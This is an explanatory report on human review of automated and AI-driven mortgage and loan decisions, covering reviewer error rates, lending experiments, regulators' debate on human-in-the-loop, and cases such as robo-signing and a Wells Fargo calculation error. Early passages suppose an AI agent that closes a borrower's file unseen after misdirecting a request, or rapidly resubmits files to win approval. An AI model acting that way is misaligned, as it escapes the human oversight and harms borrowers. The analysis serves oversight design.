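Approving every step in advance does not solve this. Twelve approvals on each of 240 files make 2,880 a day, so each of the eight reviewers would have to decide one a minute for six hours, leaving no time for the loans themselves. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables described AI agents as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop, and wanted to move toward testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Those firms would save money with less review, but the figures above support their point.

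A more practical design lets the agent read and sort documents by itself but stops it before the few steps that matter most. In a mortgage file, these would include changing an income or debt figure, choosing between conflicting documents, and sending anything that affects the borrower's application. Resubmission, which can already trigger one of Fannie Mae's red flags, should also be limited, because an agent tasked with getting an approval could resubmit a file much faster than an employee could.

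For the remaining steps, the reviewer needs a usable history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For the nurse's income, the entry would show the old and new figures, both pay stubs, and the reason for choosing one. A 400-line log of all this wouldn't help a reviewer who has 12 minutes, so the screen should show changed figures and unresolved conflicts first.

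According to Shaping Tomorrow, members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI and have concerns about control and accountability. A second model could compare every income figure with its source document and send mismatches to an underwriter. But this check would not count as human involvement under the UK draft guidance, and the second model might misread a blurred pay stub in the same way as the first.

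An agent can also end an application without formally declining it. Suppose it asks for a missing bank statement, sends the request to an old email address, and closes the file as incomplete after two weeks. The borrower gets no loan, and no underwriter receives the file. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence actions or engage a person's rights, so this closure could well count as one. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how businesses control agents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, rejected autonomy as "an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). A lender that uses such an agent should have a person review the files the agent closes as well as those it passes on.

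## Does human review make lending decisions better?

A review can meet every condition regulators set and still make decisions worse, because a reviewer who can correct the software's mistakes can also overturn its correct decisions. Studies of lenders have found that review sometimes improves decisions and sometimes worsens them. Reviewers helped most when they learned something about the borrower that was missing from the software's data, or noticed that the software's reasoning did not fit the case. In an experiment where reviewers had only the information the software had, they did about as well as someone choosing at random.

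### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Reviewers correct a share c of those wrong decisions (the catch rate) and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct ones. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose software decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, so its error rate, e, is 5%. Reviewers with a catch rate of 40% fix 20 of those errors. If they also overturn 3% of the 950 correct decisions, they add an average of 28.5 new errors. The lender then has an average of 58.5 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.85%.

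Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if c is more than 19 times f. Even with an f of 3%, c has to be above 57%. Equivalently, more than half of the reviewers' overrides have to be right. In this example only 20 of 48.5 are, or about 41%.

The same reviewers can help with one system and do harm with another:

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Fixed (c = 40%) | Added (f = 3%) | Wrong after review |
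|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when the system's error rate is about 7%. This is a reason to send people the files on which the system errs most often, which is the purpose of referral. A lender that improves its model may also need to change its review process, because reviewers who used to reduce errors may start adding them, even if they are as good at their jobs as before.

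The formula doesn't define an error, and refusing someone who would have repaid can still be correct under the lender's policy. Most of the studies below measure repayment or profit, which is easier to count but reveals little about mistakes such as the misread pay stub.

### Errors that cost different people different amounts

Counting all errors equally can also mislead. Suppose a bad approval costs the lender $5,000 and a wrong refusal costs it $500 in lost profit. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 errors the reviewers fixed were bad approvals and the other 5 were wrong refusals. Finally, assume the reviewers were cautious, so the 28 or so correct decisions they overturned were all approvals of people who would have repaid.

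The lender saved $77,500 on the errors the reviewers fixed and gave up $14,000 on the ones they added. If each review took 12 minutes, the 1,000 reviews took 200 hours and cost $10,000 at $50 an hour. The lender is then $53,500 better off, even though it makes more mistakes than before.

For applicants, the same review reversed 5 wrong refusals but led to 28 others being wrongly refused. It also kept 15 people from taking loans they would have failed to repay, which benefited them, though they may not have seen it that way. A lender that judges the review by its own losses would keep it, while a regulator concerned with access to credit might well object. Both positions are consistent with the figures.

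### Do reviewers correct the software's mistakes?

Neither the quality of the software nor a comparison of its performance with people's is enough to show whether human review improves lending decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, explains that a tool can predict well without outperforming people. It can also outperform people without improving their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice, for instance because they ignore them. Research on lending has the same problem. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies in which machines outperformed human lenders, one on small-business loans in China (Liu, 2022) and the other on car loans (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). Those results are about replacing people, and don't show what happens when people review the machine's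 work.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of whom made lending decisions. The borrowers were real people in an experiment. The researchers had lent each of 528 members of the public 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and let them choose how much to pay back.

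A few months later, each banker saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. The banker's pay depended on how much one of the chosen borrowers had repaid. Since every borrower had already decided how much to repay, the researchers also knew what the rejected ones would have repaid, which a real lender almost never knows.

The bankers saw each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that used all six facts or a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The table shows the average repayment per 100-point loan.

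| Support | Borrowers the bankers chose | Borrowers the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Bankers with the generic AI made a profit of about 10 points per loan and would have made about 20 by following its advice. Access to either AI did not improve the bankers' results, and bankers without AI did not do significantly better than random choice. Across both professions, when the AI graded one person two grades above the other, participants picked the higher-graded person only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored the grades.

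Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. They use the term in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. In the formula, automation bias pushes c and f toward zero, so the review costs money and changes almost nothing, whereas algorithm aversion raises f, so the review does damage.

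The experiment fairly measures how well bankers judge people from six facts, but it is a poor test of underwriting because the bankers had no pay stub to check and nobody to call. Repayment depended on how generous the borrower was with a small sum, which years of reading bank statements would not help much to predict. The AI's lead is probably inflated, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of 528 people and did not check it on a separate group.

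Real loan officers did better in an experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). All of them worked with a highly accurate algorithm, and the researchers varied whether the officers could see the main factors behind its recommendation. In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that following the algorithm was the sensible choice in most cases. Lu attributed the improvement to a fairly small number of cases in which an officer corrected the algorithm's error, and said that officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The error condition would predict this result for an accurate system.

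Signs that the algorithm had contradicted itself distinguished the good overrides from the bad ones. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant even though the factors it highlighted, such as steady pay and no missed payments, mostly favored approval. Officers who could see the factors did not disagree much more often, but they were better at choosing which recommendations to override. *The Power of Disagreement* also found that differences between how people and algorithms decide led to more disagreement without making the collaboration more valuable. An underwriter whose style simply differs from the model's will override it more, but the lender should not expect to gain from that.

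In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found a compatible result in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. The two experiments share two authors, so they are not fully independent evidence that explanations help.

Other research, like the studies Sargeant and colleagues cited, is less encouraging about explanations. Researchers who wanted the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight described one experiment in The Parliament Magazine. People in it did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it repeatedly. Explanations may help when the reviewer has something to check them against, such as a pay stub, which would reconcile these findings with the more encouraging ones.

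Green and Chen's 2019 online experiments covered loans and pretrial release. Later papers describe the experiments' result on accuracy in conflicting ways, and neither version is a sound basis for a conclusion about professional underwriters.

### Do reviewers add useful information?

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can improve on its predictions only by reasoning better, which the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not do. Improving on them is easier with new information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data (this f is unrelated to the error rate above), and the human's as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that nobody recorded and ε is noise, such as tiredness or an applicant's manner. Human review adds value when U improves the prediction more than ε worsens it.

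Chen and colleagues tried to measure both at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has lent in three ways. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020. Software then made them alone until mid-2023, when the company brought people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the software could charge risky borrowers. Competition was also pushing the company toward businesses with less informative formal records.

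Under the new arrangement, the AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who took the application. The officer then makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons, so the process is much closer to a meaningful review than clicking a button.

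The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers offered 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the AI recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms.

The average includes many failures, since the officer's changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme cases, the worst change lowered profit by 23.6% of the amount lent, while the best raised it by only 11.4%.

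The comparison depends on assumptions about what would have happened under the AI's terms. One is that borrowers would have been just as likely to default at the AI's higher interest rates. Another is that the company would have lent the money elsewhere whenever the AI recommended a refusal. The officers' credit limits were 27% larger on average, so much of the extra profit came from lending more rather than from earning more on each yuan. The calculation also does not subtract the officers' pay. The company could not keep records of rejected applicants, but Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, because officers rarely rejected anyone the AI had approved, so the missing cases are mostly people whom both turned down. That is reasonable for estimating profit, but the missing records make it impossible to identify people whom both were wrong to refuse.

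Loan officers added more value when their notes recorded what the researchers call soft information. These were things the data had missed, such as family members who would support the business, or an explanation for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. The effects of this information were worth roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the amount lent.

Officers added less value when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, when the colleague who took the application worked in a remote area that was hard to monitor, and when they had approved fewer loans than their peers. These conflicts of interest reduced their contribution by about 0.6 to 1 percentage point. The average contribution was only 0.2 percentage points, so one such conflict could easily cancel it. The officers' changes were also less valuable during busy hours and on the working days around national holidays, which supports the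 earlier concern about reviewers who have 72 seconds for a file.

The study also found signs of algorithm aversion. One officer told the researchers that after more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model". The evidence that aversion made officers add less value is weaker than the study's other evidence. The researchers counted requests to borrowers for facts the AI had already processed as a sign of aversion, and found that officers who made them added less value. But asking for a pay stub again is also how an officer would discover that software had read $5,200 as $520.

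In July 2024 the company began to consider loan quality, including default rates, when it evaluated officers. Soft information then added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but the effects of fatigue and aversion got worse, perhaps because officers who answer for defaults feel more need to change something. A lender that ties reviewers' pay to results therefore can't expect every problem to shrink.

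Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), which comes closer to isolating the effect of human discretion. It concerned trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. All the lenders received recommendations from the same automated system, but the experimenters gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from those recommendations. On average, the lenders with more freedom reduced their credit risk more than the others did. The effect was strongest for private companies without social media accounts, presumably because the software had little information about them. Trade credit is short-term, has no stated interest rate and depends on a continuing sale of goods, so a supplier may know things about a customer that a bank would not.

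All of this evidence comes from business lending, and most of it measures money. An experiment in child protection better shows the effect on the people concerned. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly gave teams of US social workers access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score. The workers' notes suggest that having the score left them freer to think about what had changed in the family, and they did not simply investigate the families with high scores. The researchers estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse.

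That trial added software to human judgment, whereas a lender that introduces human review is usually adding human judgment to software. Each team in the trial had about five members and considered information the algorithm lacked. An underwriter for personal loans works alone on a file that contains little the model has not used. A mortgage underwriter can ask about a gap in employment or a gift from a parent, and so has more opportunity to add information.

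### Do reviewers reduce discrimination?

The Joint Research Centre designed its experiment mainly to test whether human review makes decisions better. One group of participants used a generic AI that favored men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them the grades it gave for gender and nationality. They told the other group, which used a fair AI, that it avoided this problem. Participants followed both AIs equally often.

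That is a poor result for human oversight, because real reviewers get much less help spotting bias. A lender's model is very unlikely to display a plus sign next to "male", and a bias that works through employment gaps is rarely visible in a single file. If professionals do not correct a bias that someone has pointed out, they are unlikely to correct one they have to find themselves.

Without AI, participants as a whole favored women and Germans. With the generic AI, their choices shifted toward men, and Italians did worse than before. According to the conference paper, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them, but according to the detailed analysis in the full report, it shrank. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to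 prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Participants were also less likely to choose someone from the other country, and their stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. But some of this evidence comes from the hiring half of the experiment. Bankers who worked without AI showed no significant discrimination by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income. The results are therefore better evidence that reviewers pass on a system's bias than that bankers add much of their own.

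In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Underwriters have little chance to improve if they never learn what happened in the cases where they overrode the AI.

The field experiments in lending are more encouraging. Lu told ASU News that human-AI collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted, and treated this as a gain in fairness. It helps the applicants who would have been wrongly rejected, but it doesn't show that groups are treated equally, because most of the benefit could go to one group. Lu and Zhang's experiment gives more direct evidence about discrimination. Evaluators' gender bias fell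 when they had both extensive information and machine explanations.

These results are broadly compatible with the Joint Research Centre's. In the microloan experiment, more evidence and an explanation led people to reconsider their own first impressions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people had to resist a bias in the AI system and had little evidence to help them do so. Human review seems better at correcting reviewers' first impressions than at correcting a system's bias. A lender with a biased model should fix the model rather than rely on underwriters to offset the bias in each file.

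### What happens after the ten-thousandth file

Each banker in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices. An underwriter who spends 12 minutes on a file makes that many in under two and a half hours, and keeps doing so for years. Automation bias can grow over that time, because it is natural to read a file less closely after a hundred correct recommendations in a row.

Lending studies offer little evidence on whether human review improves decisions, so the evidence has to come from other fields. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using the tool. The paper divides a tool's total effect into an immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and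 a habituation effect, the change that comes with continued use. If a tool raises the share of correct decisions by 4 percentage points at first and growing inattention then reduces that gain by 3 points, a short trial would measure a gain of 4 points even though the lasting gain is 1.

They also define a "skilling effect", the difference between people who lose the tool after using it and people who never had it. This bears on whether a lender's underwriters could return to manual work if the software failed. Out of habit, people who see an algorithm make early mistakes may also keep distrusting it after it becomes reliable.

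Better software may make reviewers less attentive. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a very good AI can produce worse joint results than a weaker one. The error formula shows how this could happen. If a system errs on 5% of files and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, the final error rate is 3%, leaving aside correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the lender cuts the system's error rate to 4% but reviewers relax and catch only 10% of the errors, the final rate rises to 3.6%. The effect has limits, since a system that errs on 1% of files would have a lower final error rate than either, even with no review.

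All the lending experiments tested software that gives a grade, a recommendation or loan terms. None tested a language model that summarizes a file for an underwriter, a gap that matters more each year. To find an omission, the underwriter has to read the file that the summary was supposed to replace. Underwriters could therefore catch a much smaller share of omissions than of bad scores, so a lender cannot apply the catch rates from these studies to summaries.

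### The dispute over the human in the loop

Regulators also disagreed publicly about generative AI in 2026. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had told the Bank of England their usual ways of validating and controlling software were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core work.

In May, two officials questioned whether a human in the loop is an adequate control, as Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). One was from the Bank of England. The article's summary places the other at the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, but another version names IOSCO, the securities regulators' body. The officials objected to relying on a person to check individual outputs of generative AI, and wanted firms to make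 someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they had the technology.

There is a good case for this position when a system is usually right and produces a large volume of output, because reviewers then have to be very accurate to improve on it and get little practice at finding errors. Having a reviewer sign off on each output can also make everyone else less careful. If the document-reading software misreads one pay stub format, an underwriter may correct the same mistake 50 times, while someone responsible for the whole process would have a reason to get the software fixed.

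Others argued for keeping people close to decisions. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Merkeviciute, an official of the European Banking Authority, said human bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how a bank uses AI and how it reaches its outcomes. Herbert Swaniker, a technology lawyer at Clifford Chance, said banks need to show "how decisions are made and who is overseeing these risks". After a case study of lending, HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, called human judgment indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

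The experiments fit the point about ambiguous cases well, but they don't justify the word "indispensable." The system errs more often on ambiguous files, and a conversation or a document is most likely to change the decision in those cases. The Chinese lender had operated without loan officers for more than two years, and brought them back when it wanted borrowers whose applications were ambiguous.

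The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Being able to explain a decision doesn't require approving it in advance, and an executive who answers for the whole process could still require underwriters to read every difficult file. Also, the officials were discussing generative AI, so their remarks are not a judgment on underwriters who review credit scores.

Making someone responsible for a lending process does not replace human review for the individual borrower. Processes are judged by their average results, and one that is right 99% of the time may satisfy everyone responsible for it. An applicant whose pay stub was misread still needs someone to open their file. EU and UK law entitles many refused applicants to this kind of review, and a lender cannot meet that obligation by naming an accountable executive. The lender can, however, review decisions after they are made and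 only for applicants who ask. This is much less work than reviewing every output, and the reviewer is likely to have new information because the applicant can supply it.

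## What counts as a failed oversight control?

An oversight control is anything a lender does to prevent, catch or trace wrong decisions, such as an underwriter's review, a limit on overrides, a test of a new model, or a log. A control fails if it could not have worked or if people did not carry it out, regardless of whether the borrower repaid. When an applicant complains and an employee finds that software misread a pay stub, the lender can correct that one decision, but it still has to work out whether its oversight failed.

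An oversight control fails when the reviewer doesn't check the software's recommendation, even if the loans turn out well. Suppose an underwriter checks a nurse's pay stubs, calls her employer and approves the loan, but a year later the hospital closes her ward and she stops paying. The control still worked, because the underwriter had verified her income. Now suppose another underwriter approves 500 loans on the software's recommendation without opening any of the files. This control has failed, even if the software was right about 97% of the loans and the default figures look excellent because 485 of them are sound. The lender may discover the failure only when something changes, for instance when an updated document reader starts misreading pay stubs from one large employer and nobody catches the errors.

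One missed error doesn't prove that a review failed, because careful reviewers miss errors too. An underwriter who normally catches 60% of misread incomes has a 40% chance of missing any particular one, but only about a 1% chance of missing five in a row if the errors are equally easy to spot and unrelated. After five straight misses, the lender should check whether the underwriter is reading the files.

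### Design failure and operating failure

An oversight control can fail in its design, meaning it would not work even if everyone followed it, or in its operation, meaning it is sound but people don't follow it.

Suppose a lender requires underwriters to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio before refusing anyone, but the software has misread an applicant's monthly income of $5,200 as $520. The screen shows the wrong income alongside monthly debts of $1,300, so the underwriter gets a ratio of 250% instead of 25% and confirms the refusal. This is a design failure because the underwriter did everything required, but the procedure could not catch the mistake when it used the same wrong figure as the software. Putting the pay stub on the screen would help, but more training would not.

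Suppose the lender requires underwriters to compare the pay stub with the extracted income. They do so for some months, but when applications pile up in the spring, two of the eight underwriters start ticking the box without looking. This is an operating failure. The lender needs to supervise those two and recheck their files.

Whether a control failed in design or in operation affects how far back the lender has to look. A design failure can affect every file since the procedure began, while an operating failure may be limited to certain people or weeks.

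In practice, design failures and operating failures often overlap. If the lender gives its underwriters 72 seconds per file, they will skip the comparison, and a manager may blame them for it. But the fault is in the design, because a competent, honest employee could not have followed the procedure in that time. Managers have some incentive to blame the underwriters anyway, since managers usually set the staffing levels.

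### Seven kinds of failure

A failed control may breach a law, a contract with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, supervisory guidance, or only the lender's own policy. The table covers controls on systems the lender has approved. An employee's use of an unapproved tool is a different problem, because the lender may have no control over it.

| Failure | Evidence that would prove it | Requirement it may breach |
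|---|---|---|
| Required review skipped | The decision went out before anyone opened the file | Fannie Mae's underwriting duties, for loans it buys; EU or UK data protection law, if the lender needed the review to avoid a solely automated decision; otherwise the lender's policy |
| Nominal review | Sign-offs too fast for reading, reviewers' own testimony, or repeated approval of obvious errors | The same rules, and court rules if the reviewer signed under oath |
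| Reviewer without authority | System permissions that allow only comments, or a manager who cancels every reversal | EU or UK data protection law; Article 26 of the EU's AI Act from December 2027 |
| Overrides without rules or records | No written criteria, no reasons on file, or different results for similar applicants | Fair lending or consumer protection law, depending on the results; the lender's credit policy |
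| Reasons that do not match the decision | Notices that name factors other than the ones that caused the refusal | Regulation B in the United States |
| Changed model or vendor product without a new check | A release date with no test after it | Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's AI rules; the US rule on home valuation models; bank guidance, which is not enforceable |
| Missing logs | Files for which the lender cannot reconstruct the data, the output and the human decision | Article 26 of the AI Act from December 2027; contracts that require the lender to account for its AI use |

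A skipped review is fairly easy to prove, because the system records whether anyone opened the file. A nominal review leaves the same record as a real one, so an investigator needs other evidence of what the reviewer did. A low number of reversals is weak evidence that reviewers lack authority, since the software may be accurate. An investigator can learn more by checking the system permissions, or by asking an underwriter to reverse a test decision and seeing whether the change takes effect.

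Lenders can easily overlook changes to vendor products because the vendor can make them without the lender doing anything. A lender that tested a document reader in January may be using a different version in March. Unless its contract requires the vendor to announce updates, the lender may not know that it needs to test again.

Missing logs can hide all the other failures. A lender without logs may have reviewed every file carefully but be unable to prove it, so it cannot rely on those reviews as a defense. An investigator still cannot conclude from a missing log that no review happened.

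Some of these failures breach no specific law. For example, if a US credit card company skips the human review that its own policy requires for certain refusals, it has not broken a federal rule on reviews, because there is none. In the Earnest case, described below, however, Massachusetts treated a lender's failure to follow its own policy as part of an unfair business practice.

Three cases show these failures in detail. In one of the first two, people signed sworn statements without reading them, and in the other, ordinary software contained a wrong formula. Neither involved modern AI, but both are useful because official investigators described them closely and the same failures can occur with newer systems.

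### Robo-signing, exposed in 2010

A mortgage servicer collects a borrower's payments and, if they stop, may foreclose, taking the home to recover the debt. In many US states it has to go to court first. The servicer files an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes, and judges often decide the case on that document without a trial. The person who signs the affidavit is therefore the human check on the servicer's computer records before the borrower loses the home.

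*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), defined robo-signing as signing foreclosure documents automatically, without verifying the facts. The inspector general examined the five largest servicers of federally insured mortgages. A team leader at one of them, Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. In an eight-hour day, that left him at most 72 seconds for each.

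The most detailed account is the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), in which some employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank had given signers the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duties except signing. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. Notaries, who are supposed to watch people sign, stamped up to 1,000 documents a day without doing so.

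Signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008, the managers responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 1–2 days. Signers were told by email to expect the documents at 9 a.m., set aside 30 minutes for them, and return them by noon. They often signed more than 100 in a morning, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each if they spent 30 minutes signing.

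One mid-level manager then tried to prove that the department needed more people by having her staff read and verify each affidavit before signing it. She planned to continue for two weeks, but within a few days the backlog was so large that her superiors noticed and ordered her to stop. The control was sound on paper, because the law required signers to know what they were swearing to. Her trial showed that the department didn't have enough staff to comply. The operating failure therefore resulted from a design failure that management knew about.

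The practice existed at Wells Fargo by March 2008 and lasted at least until October 2010, when the bank began to train its signers and notaries. The banks' own checks did not expose it. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the OTS (then the federal supervisor of savings banks), found that servicers had carried out few internal audits of foreclosures and that those audits had missed the basic problems.

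Borrowers' lawyers did much to expose the signing of unread affidavits. Nicolle Bradbury was facing foreclosure in Maine when Thomas Cox, a former lawyer for lenders, took her case. The court had already approved the foreclosure and had only to decide the exact sum she owed, according to ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*. Cox followed up on another lawyer's questioning of Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, Ally's mortgage business. Stephan testified that he did not read them. Fannie Mae, which had brought the case, tried and failed to keep the testimony from the public, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*. The court found that Fannie Mae had submitted an affidavit in bad faith, dismissed the foreclosure, and ordered it to pay Bradbury's legal costs. Fannie Mae could still file again.

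The number of people who wrongly lost their homes is harder to establish. The federal examiners read about 2,800 files from 14 servicers, which handled more than two-thirds of the market. The borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Some affidavits misstated the amount, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of these errors counted against the borrower. The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was protected as a member of the armed forces, or was in a trial loan modification.

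So a control can fail almost completely even when most of the decisions it was supposed to check are right. But the review was not designed to measure wrongful foreclosures, and the agencies said it could not give a reliable estimate of them. Examiners chose many of the files by judgment and did not analyze each borrower's full payment history. A file could therefore show that a borrower was seriously behind even if the servicer had caused the default by crediting payments to the wrong account.

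The evidence about Wells Fargo has its own limits. The inspector general tested only 14 of the bank's completed foreclosures, and found that employees had robo-signed the affidavits in all of them. The bank first named 14 signers and notaries and allowed interviews with only 5. It eventually disclosed 35 signers and notaries, and investigators interviewed 33 of them with the bank's managers and lawyers in the room. The bank had no chance to comment on the draft report because it was negotiating a settlement with the Justice Department. No trial tested the inspector general's findings, whereas the finding of bad faith in Maine came from a court.

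In April 2011 the agencies took formal action against all 14 servicers and required them to hire independent firms to look for harmed borrowers. In February 2012 the five largest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. More than $20 billion of it was for relief such as reducing borrowers' debts. Signers now had to review reliable evidence of the default before signing, and servicers had to train and supervise them. The OCC issued guidance in April 2013 requiring larger banks to review foreclosures before completing them, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

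### The Wells Fargo calculation error

Many borrowers who fall behind can avoid foreclosure through a loan modification, which changes the terms so that they can afford the payments. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. The CFPB found in its *Consent Order* (2022) that, from at least 2011 until April 2018, errors in the software's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees used in the calculation, and the bank refused some people who should have qualified.

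The actual eligibility rules were complicated, but a simplified example shows how an inflated fee could make an eligible borrower appear ineligible. Suppose a borrower qualifies only if her total debt, including fees, is below $200,000. She owes $197,500 plus $1,000 in fees, so she qualifies. If the software puts the fees at $3,000, her total becomes $200,500, which is over the limit. A borrower who owes $150,000 would qualify with either fee. The error changes the result only for people near the limit, so someone who checks a handful of ordinary files may well conclude that it does no harm.

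Wells Fargo learned of the calculation error in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it had not affected borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank also tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some people modifications. According to the law firm WBK's summary of the later lawsuit, the bank detected the error twice before fixing it.

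This case is therefore a good example of a change without a new check. Corrections also need testing, and the direct test would have been to rerun every past refusal with the right fees and count how many results changed. An employee who looked only at the software's answer could not have caught the error, because the answer already included the wrong fee. Refused borrowers were also unlikely to catch it unless the bank showed them the figures.

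The bank's internal review revealed the error. When the bank first disclosed it in August 2018, it said the error had ended in 2015 (Fortune, 2018). Three months later, it extended the period to April 2018 and raised its count of the people affected (Fortune, 2018). Borrowers sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the cause as an "algorithmic error" in its *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020).

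| Date and source | People or accounts affected | Foreclosures | Money for borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, bank filing (Fortune) | About 625 | About 400 | $8 million set aside |
| November 2018, bank filing (Fortune) | 870 | About 545 | – |
| October 2020, court order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) | About 870 | More than 500 | $15 million already paid, plus an $18.5 million settlement |
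| December 2022, federal order (CFPB) | About 3,200 accounts | Included, but not counted separately | About $77.2 million |

The last row may use a broader definition, because it counts all accounts with a wrong outcome when the bank assessed options for avoiding foreclosure. The $77.2 million may also include earlier payments. Even so, the final count is about five times the first, which is a reason to treat a lender's first estimate of a software error with caution.

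The error may not have caused every foreclosure in the table. Some borrowers would probably have lost their homes even with a modification, because they could not have kept up with the new payments. For the others, the loss was severe. The borrowers' expert estimated total damages of $65 million, including lost home equity. Under the 2020 settlement, each of the 510 class members was to receive between $14,000 and $119,934 for economic losses, and a separate $1 million fund paid 121 claims for severe emotional distress. A supplemental settlement of $21.8 million in January 2022 brought the total to $40.3 million, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*.

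The bank publicly admitted the calculation error in 2018. It neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings, and because it settled the lawsuit, no court decided whether it had broken its contracts with borrowers. The CFPB's order required more than $2 billion for customers and a $1.7 billion penalty, as WBK's *CFPB Closes 2022 with $3.7 Billion Consent Order Against National Bank* explains, but those sums also covered car loans and deposit accounts.

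The same order describes a smaller error that human reviewers would have found even harder to see. From July 2013 to September 2018, the bank wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead, so it never assessed them for a type of modification that required no application. Because they were never assessed, there was no refusal for anyone to review or appeal. The bank was paying these borrowers about $2.4 million.

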